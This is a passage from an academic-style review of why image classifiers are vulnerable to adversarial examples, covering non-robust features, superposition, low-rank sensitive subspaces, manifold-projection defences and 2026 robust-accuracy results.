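Two rival accounts attribute adversarial examples to what networks have learned, whether or not the perturbation leaves the manifold. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features. These patterns predict the class well, but people do not notice them and small perturbations can reverse them. Their main evidence is the relabelling experiment, in which training on perturbed images with wrong labels still produced a useful classifier.

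Frozen random weights alone cannot explain that result. A perturbation along the first network's frozen weights would train the second network to detect a direction in which ordinary images do not vary, which would not help it classify unaltered test images. At least part of the perturbation must therefore carry information about the classes. Cluster offsets and informative low-variance directions would both count as non-robust features. Shamir and colleagues instead attribute the result to the position of the decision boundary.

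Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features do not explain why robust networks generally have perceptual manifolds of much lower dimension. This objection depends on how well they measure dimension. They also argue that accepting such features is a concession when we could try to make machine vision more like human vision, but this argument concerns the goals of research rather than the causes of adversarial vulnerability.

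Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are fragile because they store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This works when few features are present at once. The features cannot all be orthogonal, so each one slightly activates many others. An attacker can change a target feature a lot by adding a little of every feature that overlaps with it. With 100 features stored in random directions in 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.22. Small changes to the other 99 can then move the target about 2.2 times as far as a direct change of the same total length.

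To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The networks without adversarial training had about twice as much average interference between features as those with it.

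Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real classifier, so their evidence there is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's internal activity with a few features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. An attack with many small steps raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they cannot say how much superposition matters in real networks.

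Superposition is compatible with off-manifold vulnerability. In the small networks used to study superposition, each input contains only some of the 100 features, so when features are rare, the data lie on many low-dimensional pieces that together span the whole space. An attack that adds many absent features leaves the local piece but uses only directions that occur elsewhere in the data. The same pattern could reconcile the findings of Xiao and colleagues with those of Srinivas and colleagues.

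### A small subspace that holds much of the attack

The network's own weights can also identify sensitive directions. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, start from the identity max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2. For any given vector z, taking absolute values has the same effect as one reflection. Replacing every ReLU layer with such a reflection turns the network, at a given input, into a fixed linear part plus a correction that responds to only one input direction per ReLU layer. (This leaves aside the constants that each layer adds.)

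Johnson and Rim's convolutional network for MNIST has seven such directions out of 784, counting the extra ReLU layers needed to express its pooling steps. AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 10% of the image's length, reduced accuracy by 28.01 percentage points. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven directions, accuracy fell by only 9.20 points, compared with 25.42 points when they removed seven random directions instead.

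The seven directions matter more than random ones, but most of a perturbation's length may lie outside them. If a perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary, removing a small part that helps it cross is enough to undo it. Moving along the seven directions worked less well, reducing accuracy by only 7.79 points even with steps up to three times as long as AutoAttack's.

A small effective subspace is also expected for any data. To first order, the choice among ten classes depends on nine differences between scores, so at most nine directions matter at any image. Johnson and Rim derive their directions from the network and do not compare them with the data manifold. Measuring how much images vary along the seven directions would show whether the sensitive subspace is mainly on or off the manifold.

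They also tested whether attacks transfer between networks. Direct attacks with perturbations 7.5% as long as the image reduced the accuracy of a network trained with their method to 94.94%. Perturbations of the same size made for a second network, trained the same way from different random weights, reduced it to 97.28%. Some errors transferred, which suggests that the two networks had learned some of the same weaknesses, because off-manifold gradients produced by independent frozen weights would have almost nothing in common.

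### Projection onto the manifold as a defence

Projecting each input back onto the data manifold before classifying it should stop attacks that depend on leaving the manifold. This defense works perfectly when the data lie exactly in a known subspace, but it has been disappointing on real images. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, the draft of their paper on slow learning, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) write that reducing data to its principal components does not make networks as robust as the theory suggests, citing Alemany and Pissinou (2020) and Aparne and colleagues (2022). They attribute the shortfall to slow learning off the manifold.

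A simpler explanation is that an attacker who knows about the projection can perturb the image within the components that remain. Xiao and colleagues approximated this by restricting an attack to the 500 leading components, which left 12% accuracy, compared with 5% for an unrestricted attack. They had not retrained the network on projected images, which might have helped. For a network with a random gradient, keeping 500 of 3,072 directions makes the shortest successful perturbation about 2.5 times as long, which is not enough to protect the network if the original perturbation was tiny.

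Projection onto a curved manifold looks more promising in the experiment with letters, where the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original. However, Stutz and colleagues gave the search the correct letter and font. A real defence would have to work these out from the perturbed image, which is the original classification problem.

A learned manifold can also be too coarse for photographs. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder altered images far more than the adversarial perturbations did. Projecting images with such a model could remove the perturbation, but would also remove detail the classifier needs.

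Several defences use better generative models to move an input back towards the data. One is diffusion purification, which Salvatore and colleagues list among the notable alternatives to adversarial training. Such defences are hard to evaluate because this projection may involve a search or random noise that masks the gradient. Johnson and Rim recall that most defences in one conference's proceedings depended on obscured gradients and failed once attackers took this into account. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the defence works if the attack did not target the projection.

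### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training remains the standard defence in 2026. According to Johnson and Rim, it has consistently withstood attacks designed against it, and its main drawback is cost. The leading methods on RobustBench add synthetic training images from diffusion models, so generative models now help train robust classifiers as well as clean their inputs.

The highest robust accuracy that Salvatore and colleagues quote for CIFAR-10 is 71.07%, for a network published in 2023. This network misclassifies about 29% of test images when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255, including images it gets wrong without any attack. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

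Robustness also depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. Johnson and Rim trained an MNIST network with 40-step attacks limited to 7.5% of the image's norm. Its accuracy was 96.64% under attacks of that size but only 76.03% when they doubled the limit.
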